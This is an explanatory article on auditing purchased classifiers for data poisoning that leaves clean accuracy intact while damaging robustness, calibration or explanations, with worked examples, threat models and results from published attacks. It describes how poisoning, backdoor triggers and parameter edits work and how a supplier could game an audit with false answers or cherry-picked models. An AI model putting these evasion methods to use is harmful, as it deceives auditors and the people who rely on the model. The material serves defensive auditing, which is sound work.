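# Why accuracy-only audits miss poisoning of robustness, calibration and explanations, and which checks expose it

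## What clean accuracy measures and what it leaves out

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or the name of a species for a photograph. Engineers now rarely write classifiers as explicit rules. They collect examples with known labels, called training data, and run an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the known ones. Anyone who can alter the training data has some influence over the resulting trained model.

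Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes an early case in which researchers trained a spam filter on junk messages containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter then blocked more legitimate mail. This kind of poisoning makes a model worse at its job, and Vassilev and colleagues write that accuracy and similar figures usually expose it. But *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a class of "robustness attacks", some of which make a model easier to fool with slightly altered inputs without reducing its performance on unaltered ones, so a buyer who checks only ordinary performance would not notice them.

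Testers usually check a model on labelled examples held out from training. Clean accuracy is the share of these inputs, left unaltered, that the model labels correctly. If a mushroom-identification app correctly names 93 of 100 new photographs, its clean accuracy is 93%. An acceptance test, which a buyer runs before taking delivery of a model or putting it to use, can measure clean accuracy alone.

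Buyers often need more from a model than clean accuracy. "Secondary properties" is a convenient name for robustness, calibration and explanations, though they are no less important than accuracy in a mushroom app.

Robust accuracy is the share of held-out inputs that the model still labels correctly after an attack makes the most damaging small change it can find within a set limit. Suppose an attack alters the pixels of each of the hundred mushroom photographs by amounts too small to notice, choosing the changes that do the most damage. If the app still names 60 correctly, its robust accuracy for changes of that size is 60%. The true figure may be lower, because the attack can miss changes that would have caused more errors. A certified radius doesn't depend on an attack. It is the distance around a single input within which the label provably does not change. The certified radii relevant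 here come from randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. The label may also stay the same beyond the radius, but this isn't guaranteed.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on fifty days is well calibrated if it rains on about forty of them. An attribution is an explanation that assigns each input feature a share of the prediction. For a refused loan, it might assign most of the decision to existing debts and a little to a recent change of address.

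### Same labels, different models

The case against relying on clean accuracy comes from looking at what goes into each of these measurements. Let $f$ be the function that takes an input $x$ and returns a score for every possible label, with the scores adding up to 1. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, extract two things from those scores:

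$$F(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x), \qquad z(x) = \max_k f_k(x).$$

$F(x)$ is the label with the highest score, and $z(x)$, the confidence, is that score itself. On $N$ held-out inputs $x_n$ with true labels $y_n$, clean accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[F(x_n)=y_n\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the equation holds and 0 if it does not. The scores enter this formula only through the question of which one is largest, and the model enters it only at $N$ points. Any change to $f$ that keeps the same label on top at those points leaves clean accuracy exactly where it was.

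Robust accuracy for changes up to size $\epsilon$ replaces the condition $F(x_n)=y_n$ with a stricter one, that $F(x_n+\gamma)=y_n$ for every change $\gamma$ no larger than $\epsilon$, so it depends on the model's labels throughout a neighbourhood of each test point. An attack tries only some of these changes. Calibration is measured at the test points themselves, but it also uses the model's top score $z$ as its confidence. In a perfectly calibrated model, a fraction $z$ of the predictions with confidence $z$ are right. Clean accuracy depends only on which class has the top score, not on the value of $z$.

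Explanations depend on something else again. Many attribution methods for neural networks compute a gradient, meaning the rate at which a score changes as each input feature changes, and no rate of change appears in the formula for clean accuracy. Other methods run the model on altered inputs. One of these is partial dependence, a common explanation for tabular data, which Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, write as

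$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\left(X_i^{c|=v}\right).$$

Here $X_i^{c|=v}$ is row $i of the dataset with variable $c$ set to $v$. To see how a heart-disease model depends on age, an analyst sets everyone's age to 30, averages the model's outputs, then repeats this for 31, and so on. Most of these rows don't describe real patients. For example, one might combine an age of 30 with a 75-year-old's blood pressure and cholesterol. The model's accuracy on real patients therefore doesn't determine its outputs on these rows.

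A small example shows how much two models can differ under these definitions. The input is a single feature $x$, the labels are "no" and "yes", and the six held-out points are at −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Their true labels are no, no, yes, yes, yes and yes. Model A gives "yes" the score $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and model B gives it $1/(1+e^{-10(x-0.9)})$. Each model outputs "yes" when its score exceeds one half, which means $x > 0$ for model A and $x > 0.9$ for model B. No test point lies between 0 and 0.9, so the two models give all six points the same labels, and both misclassify the point at −1.

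Their confidences differ. Model A has confidence 0.731 at the two points nearest to zero, 0.881 at the next two and 0.953 at the outermost two. Model B has confidence 0.731 at $x=1$ and above 0.9999 at every other point, including the one it gets wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 83.3% (5 of 6) | 83.3% (5 of 6) |
| Smallest distance to the boundary | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Robust accuracy, changes up to 0.5 | 83.3% (5 of 6) | 66.7% (4 of 6) |
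| Mean confidence | 85.5% | 95.5% |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | +2.1 points | +12.2 points |

The last row is the signed calibration gap, which is positive when a model is overconfident. The models have the same accuracy, which is the only number an accuracy test reports, but they differ on other measures, including their gradients. At $x=2$, model A's score for "yes" rises by about 0.105 per unit of $x$, while model B's rises by less than 0.0002.

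With one feature, an attribution can only credit that feature. Suppose we add a second feature that equals the first at all six points, and let model C be model A with the second feature substituted for the first. Models A and C give the same labels and confidences on the test set, so neither accuracy nor a calibration test can tell them apart. But a gradient gives all the credit to the first feature in model A and all of it to the second in model C. This difference would matter to a lender if the first feature were a borrower's income and the second a stand-in for ethnicity.

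In large networks, too, calibration can worsen a great deal while accuracy stays the same. Emde and colleagues, who state that neither calibration nor accuracy can be inferred from the other, took a ResNet-50 (a standard image classifier) and searched for tiny pixel changes that shift its confidence without changing any predicted label. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories, these changes raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.70% to 47.23%. In a network trained to resist attacks, changes of the same size raised the gap from 9.03% to at most 13.54%. These experiments show how far confidence can move while labels stay fixed, but they altered the inputs of unpoisoned models, so they are not evidence about poisoning itself.

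Baniecki and colleagues cite two research groups that proposed fine-tuning a neural network (training it a little further) so that its explanations become misleading while it performs about as well as before.

### Where the argument stops

This shows that such pairs of models exist. Since models A, B and C did not come from training runs, it doesn't show that training on real data tends to produce such pairs, let alone that an attacker who controls part of the data can steer training towards the model he wants.

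An accuracy-only audit may still catch some poisoning, because good qualities in trained networks tend to go together. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025) measured nine qualities of 326 ImageNet classifiers. The more accurate models also tended to be more robust to attack, and most of the qualities improved together, though calibration was one of the exceptions. The study left out explanations because the result depends on the explanation method. An attacker who damages robustness may therefore damage accuracy too, and many published attacks do lower it somewhat.

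This gives a buyer little reassurance, partly because the correlation is loose. Hesse and colleagues compared networks from a standard training recipe with networks from a longer modern one. Average accuracy was nearly the same, at 79% and 80%. Under attack, the standard networks kept 12% of that accuracy and the others kept 47%. Under common corruptions, such as JPEG compression or a change of contrast, the standard networks did better, keeping 50% against 6%. A buyer comparing the two groups on accuracy alone could not have predicted either difference.

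Deliberate interventions can also run against the general tendency. In the same study, adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images with their correct labels, raised the share that survives attack from 0.12 to 0.52 but lowered clean accuracy from 0.82 to 0.74. The correlation across 326 models reflects how people vary architectures, datasets and training methods to build better models. It is probably a poor guide to what happens when someone deliberately changes one property while holding accuracy fixed.

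Even when an attack lowers accuracy, the buyer may be unable to tell, because he sees only the accuracy of the model he received, not what the same training would have achieved on untouched data. If poisoning lowers a model's accuracy from 93.5% to 92%, the buyer sees 92%, which many unpoisoned models also score. To detect the drop, he needs to compare the model with a reference model, one of the same kind trained on trusted data.

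### Equally accurate models differ without any attacker

The best-known evidence on whether ordinary training produces models that match on accuracy but differ elsewhere comes from research that involves no attacker. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different models with equally strong held-out performance. They treat the held-out test as measuring only average performance on future inputs from the same source as the training data. To find out what else varies, they trained the same model repeatedly, changing only small arbitrary choices such as the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices, including a model's starting weights). They then ran stress tests, which use specially designed inputs to probe a particular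 behaviour.

D'Amour and colleagues compared fifty ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seed. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so clean accuracy barely distinguished them. On heavily pixelated copies of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose more than twentyfold, to 2.4 points. Clean accuracy had no statistically reliable correlation with accuracy on any of the image corruptions they tested, so picking the networks with the best clean accuracy would not reliably find the more robust ones.

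Pixelation is not an attack, but the same paper comes closer to one in its analysis of a simple network with a random first layer. It shows that training can produce a pair like model A and model B. Two of these networks with independently drawn first layers have practically the same error on ordinary inputs, but a single small shift, chosen to target one network and applied to every input, can triple that network's error while hardly affecting the other's.

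D'Amour and colleagues studied calibration in models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two models that differed only in the random seed of their final training stage had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data, but markedly different calibration on a fifth type that neither had encountered. Checking calibration only on ordinary held-out data can therefore miss such differences.

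Even model C, with its duplicate feature, has a counterpart in genetic risk scores. These use DNA variants so strongly correlated that a researcher can swap one for its neighbour with little effect on test error. D'Amour and colleagues used mainly British data to build 1,000 such scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. The scores did about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied far more on people outside that group. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

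Explanations vary in the same way. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on equally good models, reports that such models often produce conflicting attributions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) treats different attributions for the same decision as evidence that two models rely on different features, but not as conclusive evidence that their inner mechanisms differ.

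Researchers call a set of models that perform about equally well a "Rashomon" set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) starts from a reference model with satisfactory performance and a tolerance $\epsilon$, and defines the set as every model of the same general type whose test error is within $\epsilon$ of the reference's. A buyer who accepts any model with accuracy close enough to the reference will accept every member of this set. The members can differ in "individual-level predictions or other properties", as *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) puts it, so an attacker needs to reach only one that has the defect he wants.

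Because of the same spread across seeds, a poor result on a secondary property should not by itself be held against a supplier. An unlucky seed can produce a model that performs very badly on pixelated images or is miscalibrated on images from a new camera, even if nobody tampered with the data.

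## Preparing the test: suspects, access, reference model and sample size

Before measuring anything, a buyer who wants to distinguish tampering from an unlucky random seed needs to decide whom he suspects, establish what the supplier will let him see, choose models for comparison and work out how many test inputs each result requires. If he leaves this until he has seen the results, he can find a reason to accept or reject almost any model.

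### Who could have tampered

The suspect with the least power is an outsider who contaminates data that an honest supplier later collects. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can add examples to a training set but cannot see the rest of it, read the finished model's parameters or alter the model's later inputs. Such an attacker may need only a few examples. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) cites an attack on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, in which 400 poisoned pairs among 400 million planted a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger.

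In this case the supplier is a victim too and has reason to help. The buyer can ask to inspect the training data, or ask the supplier to retrain without the least trustworthy sources and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) recommends that developers record a cryptographic fingerprint of their label files, which stops matching if anyone changes a label. The fingerprint doesn't help if the labels were already wrong when the developer recorded it. The contamination may also come from a model the supplier started with. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed practitioners and found that 48.1% took models from third parties and trained them further, so a buyer should ask where the starting model came from.

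A dishonest supplier can tamper with more than the training data. The NIST taxonomy separates data poisoning from "model poisoning", in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters, and also lists control of the source code, including the random number generator. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that backdoors planted by editing parameters can be harder to detect and remove than those planted through data. Inspecting the training data won't reveal edits to the parameters.

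The supplier doesn't have to edit the model either. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, distinguish "hard manipulation", which changes a trained model's parameters, from "soft manipulation", in which the supplier trains many reasonable models and delivers the one that suits him. They argue that an auditor with the training data and code can expose an edit, because rerunning the code produces the unedited model. A cherry-picked model passes this check because its code and data do produce it. To detect cherry-picking, the auditor also needs a plan, registered before training, that states which models the supplier will try and how he will choose among them.

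The last suspect supplies the audit data and never touches the model. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists presenting a biased sample as evidence of fairness among the known ways to game an audit. A supplier could likewise hide poor robustness by providing only inputs far from the model's decision boundaries. Explanations computed from a background dataset are vulnerable too. Taking more measurements on the same data would not fix this, so the buyer needs their own data.

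Robust accuracy, certified radii, calibration and explanations are worth measuring no matter whom the buyer suspects, since all four describe the delivered model. The suspect's identity matters more when the buyer compares the results with those of a reference model, because it determines whose data and reference models the buyer can trust.

### What each level of access allows

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to send inputs to a system and analyse its outputs. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the network's internal activity and its gradients, and grey-box access gives a partial view of these. They call access to training data, code and documentation "outside-the-box" access. People disagree about whether a classifier's scores count as black-box output,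 so a contract should list the items the buyer will receive instead of using these labels.

| Check | Least access needed | What more access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, overall and by class | Labels | Nothing to the measurement |
| Robust accuracy | Labels, for attacks that work by trial and error | Scores guide the search; gradients permit stronger attacks |
| Certified radius from randomized smoothing | Labels for many noisy copies of each input | Weights permit other kinds of proof |
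| Calibration | Scores | Nothing to the measurement |
| Partial dependence | Scores | Nothing to the measurement |
| Gradient-based attributions | Gradients | Weights let the buyer compute the gradients himself |
| Search for contaminated examples | Training data | Original records can show who changed a label |
| Repeating the training | Training data and code | A registered search plan exposes cherry-picking |

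*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders who assess leading AI companies' systems often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields evidence about the particular system being audited.

Black-box access can be enough to find a flaw. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict outcomes after a stroke and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an implausible jump in predicted risk at, say, a certain blood pressure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models and had not been told about the planted flaws, found the planted flaw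 in 69 of 72 runs. A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24. The conditions were favourable, though, because the models had only 25 inputs, queries returned scores, the altered subgroups held 6% to 13% of the training patients, and Liu and Yang knew which three kinds of flaw their script should look for.

Chou and colleagues studied a much narrower flaw. They edited credit, income and criminal-justice models to reverse the decision about one person while keeping every other prediction in the training and validation data the same. A buyer who doesn't query that person, or someone the model treats identically, will see nothing unusual. The two studies are compatible because queries can establish that a flaw exists, and work well for broad flaws of a kind the buyer can describe, but can't establish that a model has no other flaws.

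A hosted model brings a further problem, because the supplier controls the answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates how few false answers the supplier would need to hide a disparity. In an audit with 400 queries split evenly between two groups, each answer moves one group's rate by half a percentage point, so two false answers can hide a one-point disparity. The paper proposes mixing in verification queries that expose the supplier if it alters its answer to any of them. But if the supplier picks the two answers at random, 20 verification queries among the 400 would catch it only about 10% of the time, and the auditor would need about 117 for a 50% chance.

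The supplier could also answer honestly and change the model later. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a supplier who may switch to any model of the declared type that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. They prove that if models of this type can fit any labelling of the inputs, no strategy for choosing queries limits the supplier more than random sampling does, because an answer about one input carries no information about the others. Their proof concerns fairness measures, such as the difference in approval rates between two groups, but the reasoning probably applies to other properties of the labels too.

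A buyer avoids both problems by receiving a copy of the model, testing it and deploying that same copy. If the supplier will only host the model, the buyer should at least repeat some tests after delivery, sending the queries through the same channel as ordinary traffic.

### Reference models

A robust accuracy of 60% may be excellent for one kind of model and worryingly low for another. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) similarly argues that an auditor needs some idea of which answers are likely in order to detect manipulated ones, and it represents this knowledge as a set of models she could reasonably expect for the task. Reference models give the buyer such a set.

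Ideally he trains them himself, using the supplier's architecture and training recipe, several random seeds and data he trusts. Getting enough trusted data is usually the difficulty. Lukas and Kerschbaum assume a defender who has too few trusted examples to train an accurate model from scratch. Their defences use as little as 1% of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, or 500 of its 50,000 training images. A reference model trained on 500 images would differ from the delivered one for reasons unrelated to tampering. The buyer could instead pay a third party to collect more data, or further train a public model he trusts, though he would then have to allow for the different starting point.

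The supplier's range over training seeds is easier to obtain, but it can reveal fewer kinds of problem. If an outsider contaminated the training data, every model in the range learned from that data, so the delivered model may fall well within the range despite being poisoned. The range is more useful for finding a model that someone edited individually or picked for an unusual property. Even then, the buyer should ask for the models and measure them independently, because a dishonest supplier could invent the summary figures. Ideally, the buyer would also choose the seeds and watch the supplier's code run.

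One reference model is not enough, because its robustness could be unusually high or low by chance. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% accuracy, as a supplier might on meeting a contract's accuracy target. For 100 test images per network, they then tried to prove that no pixel change up to a given size could alter the label. At one size, the proof succeeded for 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation across networks of 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy.

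### Setting thresholds beforehand

Suppose $k$ reference models score $m$ on average on some measure, with standard deviation $s$. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a new untampered model from the same process will fall below

$$L = m - t_{k-1}\, s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{k}}$$

about 5% of the time, where $t_{k-1}$ is the 95th percentile of Student's t-distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. The square root allows for the uncertainty in the average itself. With ten reference models, $L$ lies 1.92 standard deviations below the average, and with three it lies 3.37 below, so economising on reference models makes the test much more lenient.

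For Le and Cao's digit networks, the formula gives 54.3 − 1.92 × 28.9, which is slightly below zero, so no model could fail the test, however badly damaged. Their scores probably don't follow a bell curve, but another formula wouldn't make such a variable measure usable. Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, and one change size gave an average of 67.5% and a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The threshold would then be about 58%, and a damaged model might well score below that. The buyer should therefore measure his reference models first and choose settings at which their scores agree reasonably well.

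A simpler rule, which doesn't assume a bell curve, is to reject the delivered model if it does worse than all 19 of the buyer's reference models. If the delivered model comes from the same process as the reference models, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the worst, barring ties, so the rule wrongly rejects 5% of untampered models. Either rule must be stricter if the buyer runs several checks. Five independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would together reject about 23% of untampered models. Lowering each rate to 1% would reduce that to about 5%.

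These numbers should be written down before the test, along with what they apply to. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as weighing evidence against a specified claim, a scope, and criteria for whether the evidence supports the claim. A buyer's claim might be that robust accuracy is at least $L$ on 10,000 of their own inputs, under a named attack with pixel changes up to a stated size.

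Liu and Yang's experience shows why it matters to set the judging rules before seeing the results. Under the rules they had committed to in advance, 60% of the language model's 1,089 checkable problem reports failed the check. When they looked again afterwards, they found that most of the failed reports described real but small steps in the models' predictions. Had they been free to choose the rule at that point, they could have presented the same reports as mostly right. Before the first run, they also tested their audit script on simulated outcomes, found that it missed every planted subgroup, and repaired it. A buyer can check his own test in the same way by deliberately damaging one of his reference models and confirming that the model fails.

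### Why the buyer must hold the test data

The buyer should test the model on inputs that the supplier has never seen. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know about a black-box test can change a model's outputs on the test cases without fixing its underlying faults. Chou and colleagues point to the opposite trick, which is easier. The supplier can reverse the decision about a person who isn't in the held-out set without affecting reported performance.

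Even an honest supplier's test score may overstate a model's accuracy. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. When he split the test images into two halves, the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so choosing a seed by its test score gained almost nothing on new images. If a supplier trains fifty models and reports the best result on a public benchmark, a buyer will probably measure lower accuracy on fresh data, even if nobody has tampered with anything.

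Suppliers may still ask to provide the inputs. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) describes a design in which the model's owner builds a pool of candidate inputs and the auditor chooses from it. This is meant to stop the auditor from learning enough to copy the model, which is a legitimate commercial concern. But a buyer who accepts this cannot test inputs that the owner left out. Limits on the number of queries, or a neutral third party who holds the data, would protect the supplier with less risk to the buyer.

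The buyer should also keep some data in reserve. The supplier of a hosted model can record any inputs the buyer sends, so if the model fails and the supplier returns a "repaired" version, those inputs no longer give a fair test.

### How many inputs

If the true accuracy is $p$ and the buyer tests $n$ inputs drawn at random, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

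For 90% accuracy on 10,000 inputs, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/10{,}000} = 0.003$, or 0.3 percentage points. About 95% of such tests would give a result within 0.6 points of the true accuracy. For a class with 100 test inputs, the standard error is 3 points, and the 95% range is about 84% to 96%.

Comparing two models adds uncertainty. If each model is tested on its own 100 inputs, the standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points, and a drop of less than about 8 points could easily be chance. Testing both models on the same inputs helps, because difficult inputs then count against both. The standard error of the difference becomes $\sqrt{(d-\Delta^2)/n}$, where $d$ is the share of inputs that exactly one model gets right and $\Delta$ is the difference in accuracy. If $d$ is 6% and the accuracies are close, 100 shared inputs give a standard error of about 2.4 points.

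Testing more inputs can't remove real differences between networks trained from different seeds. Le and Cao tested 100 images per network, so sampling chance could account for a standard deviation of at most about 5 points in their results. The standard deviation for digits was 28.9 points, far more than that, so those networks really did differ. For the Mars pictures it was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at all but one change size, so much of that variation may come from the small test, and a larger test might reduce it.

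Overall accuracy has a more basic weakness, which no number of inputs cures. Let class $c$ make up a share $b_c$ of the test set and let the model have accuracy $a_c$ on it. Overall accuracy is then

$$A = \sum_c b_c\, a_c.$$

Suppose tampering changes the accuracy on a single class, with share $b$, from $a$ to $a'$. Every other term in the sum stays the same, so

$$A - A' = b\,(a - a') \le b.$$

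The loss reaches $b$ only if the model got every member of the class right before and gets every one wrong afterwards. A class that makes up 2% of the test set can therefore lose all its accuracy while overall accuracy falls by at most 2 percentage points. The same bound holds for overall robust accuracy. Averaging certified radii similarly dilutes the harm when an attacker targets one class's radii.

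The affected group doesn't have to be a class. Jagielski and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 images into 100 clusters of similar pictures, each holding 1% of the images on average. By adding 126 training examples, they raised the error rate on one cluster to 74%, while accuracy elsewhere stayed close to that of the clean model. At the extreme, the group is one person in a test set of $n$, and $b$ is $1/n$. Chou and colleagues tried to push individual predictions to 0.9 or 0.1, far past the decision threshold of 0.5, without worsening a model's average squared error by more than 1%. They could do this for 99.9% of people in the two larger datasets, with validation sets of roughly 2,000 and 9,800 people, but for only 30% in the smallest, with a validation set of 200, because each changed prediction affects the average more when there are fewer people.

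Dahme's study vividly illustrates the bound, but it is not strong evidence. He trained a network to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. After he changed the labels of 48 truck recordings to "car", the network classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, and he reports an overall accuracy of 87.6% both before and after. The 48 recordings were 0.5% of the dataset but about a quarter of the truck recordings available for training.

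The study is a single-author preprint with three seeds per setting, and its figures are hard to reconcile. If the clean network had recognised every truck, misclassifying 95.7% of them should have lowered overall accuracy by 2.6 points, to about 85%. Accuracy stayed at 87.6%, so either the clean network already got most trucks wrong, perhaps by calling them buses, or other classes improved enough to compensate. If only cars improved, their accuracy would have had to rise by about 3 points. Dahme gives no accuracy by class, so readers can't tell which happened. He also reports changing 192 truck labels at the highest setting, although he counts only about 182 trucks in the training data.

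The test was also small. Dahme reports a rate of 94.87% for a related attack, which equals 37 out of 39 and suggests that he had about 39 test trucks. The bound still holds because it is arithmetic, provided that $b$ is the class's share of the test set. He defines $b$ as the class's share of the training data, which is the same only if the two sets have the same class mix.

The buyer chooses the mix of his own test set, so he can keep the other classes from hiding a rare class's errors. At 90% accuracy, measuring a class's accuracy with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes 900 inputs. A random sample would need about 33,000 recordings to include 900 of trucks, but the buyer can collect 900 truck recordings directly. He can then report their accuracy separately and weight each class by its usual frequency when he computes overall accuracy. He should choose the groups before testing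 and tighten the threshold for each group as the number of groups grows. With 20 groups and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, an untampered model will fail in one group on average.

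## Testing robust accuracy

Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how far its scores are from the known labels. For a classifier, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 and 0.5 gives 0.693. A low loss on a test image means the model labels it correctly and with confidence. But the loss can still rise quickly when the image changes slightly, and robustness poisoning exploits this.

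### Low loss, high curvature

*Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that alters the pixels of the training images, by at most 3 of 255 brightness steps in the main experiments, and leaves the labels alone. The attacker chooses the alterations so that a network trained on the altered images has low loss at each image but high loss curvature around it. Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the input changes. Where curvature is high, a small change to an image can raise the loss much more than the same change would where curvature is low.

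To make this precise, let $l(x)$ be the loss at input $x$, let $h$ be a small change to the input, and let $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest curvature in any direction near $x$. If the loss curves upward in every direction there, then

$$\nabla l(x)^{T}h + \frac{\sigma_{\min}}{2}\|h\|^2 \;\le\; l(x+h)-l(x) \;\le\; \nabla l(x)^{T}h + \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{2}\|h\|^2 .$$

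Suppose the loss at $x$ is 0.1, the slope is zero and the change has length 0.1. With a largest curvature of 2, the loss can rise by at most 0.01, and the correct label's score falls from 0.905 to no less than 0.896. With a largest curvature of 200, the loss can rise by 1, which would lower the score to 0.333. With only two labels, the model would then pick the wrong one. Clean accuracy is measured at $h=0$, where the slope and curvature terms are zero, so curvature has no effect on it.

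The inequality only limits how much the loss can rise, so a higher limit doesn't guarantee that the loss will reach it. A real network's loss also doesn't have to curve upward in every direction. The evidence that the attack works therefore has to come from measurements.

He and colleagues trained three networks on each of CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet (a reduced ImageNet) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They then used several attacks to find the smallest change to an input that alters a model's label, and averaged the size of that change as a percentage of the input's size. A smaller average means a more fragile model. DeepFool is an attack built to find such minimal changes, and PGD is a common attack that takes many small steps.

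| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, untampered → poisoned | DeepFool measure (%) | PGD measure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.50 → 0.42 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.73 → 0.72 | 0.23 → 0.07 | 0.49 → 0.43 |
| TinyImageNet, DenseNet121 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.48 → 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.89 → 0.75 | 1.19 → 0.32 | 0.94 → 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.81 → 0.76 | 1.24 → 0.39 | 1.01 → 0.57 |
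| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0.78 → 0.73 | 1.21 → 0.45 | 1.48 → 0.62 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 0.95 → 0.88 | 5.39 → 1.10 | 1.98 → 0.93 |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 0.94 → 0.89 | 2.57 → 1.24 | 1.73 → 1.03 |
| SVHN, ResNet50 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 2.48 → 1.16 | 1.59 → 0.97 |

On TinyImageNet the attack does what its designers claim. Accuracy falls by a point at most, while the change DeepFool needs shrinks to about a third. But the PGD measure falls by only 12% to 16%, so the measured damage depends heavily on which attack the tester runs. On the other two datasets both measures fall a long way, but accuracy also falls by 4 to 14 points. He and colleagues call the accuracies "almost the same", which is hard to accept for a drop from 0.89 to 0.75. A buyer with a few reference models would notice that drop before running any attack.

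The damage is clearest when both networks face attacks of the same size. When PGD could alter each pixel by one brightness step (1/255), the untampered VGG16 network had an accuracy of 0.71 on CIFAR-10 and the poisoned one 0.21. Part of that gap existed before the attack, because the poisoned network's accuracy was already 14 points lower. Of the images each network labeled correctly without an attack, the untampered network still labeled about 80% correctly under attack, and the poisoned one 28%. Random Gaussian noise, which involves no attacker, reduced accuracy to 0.80 in the untampered network and 0.45 in the poisoned one.

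The attacker in these experiments could alter the whole training set but knew nothing about the network that the victim would train. He et al. also tried altering only part of CIFAR-10. Altering 20% of the images had no clear effect, as the DeepFool measure fell slightly while two other measures rose. Altering 60% lowered accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.86, but it lowered the DeepFool measure from 1.19 to 0.65. A buyer should probably worry about this case more than the headline one, since a three-point loss of accuracy is much easier to miss than a fourteen-point loss. A dishonest supplier could carry out either attack, as could whoever prepared a dataset that the supplier used without checking, but an outsider who slips a few hundred examples into a large collection could not.

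### Poisoning a model trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, is the standard way to make a model robust. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) poisoned this process in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, again by making small changes to the training images and leaving the labels correct. An accuracy-only audit is even less likely to catch this attack, because clean accuracy went up.

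| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%), untampered → poisoned | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17 → 88.07 | 46.99 → 35.44 |
| SVHN | 93.95 → 96.06 | 50.50 → 35.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15 → 62.22 | 24.30 → 18.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34 → 55.92 | 18.54 → 12.53 |

A buyer choosing from each pair on accuracy alone would pick the poisoned model every time. But if the buyer knows that the supplier used adversarial training, the high accuracy is itself suspicious. Reference models trained the same way would score about 82% on CIFAR-10, so a score of 88% from the delivered model needs an explanation.

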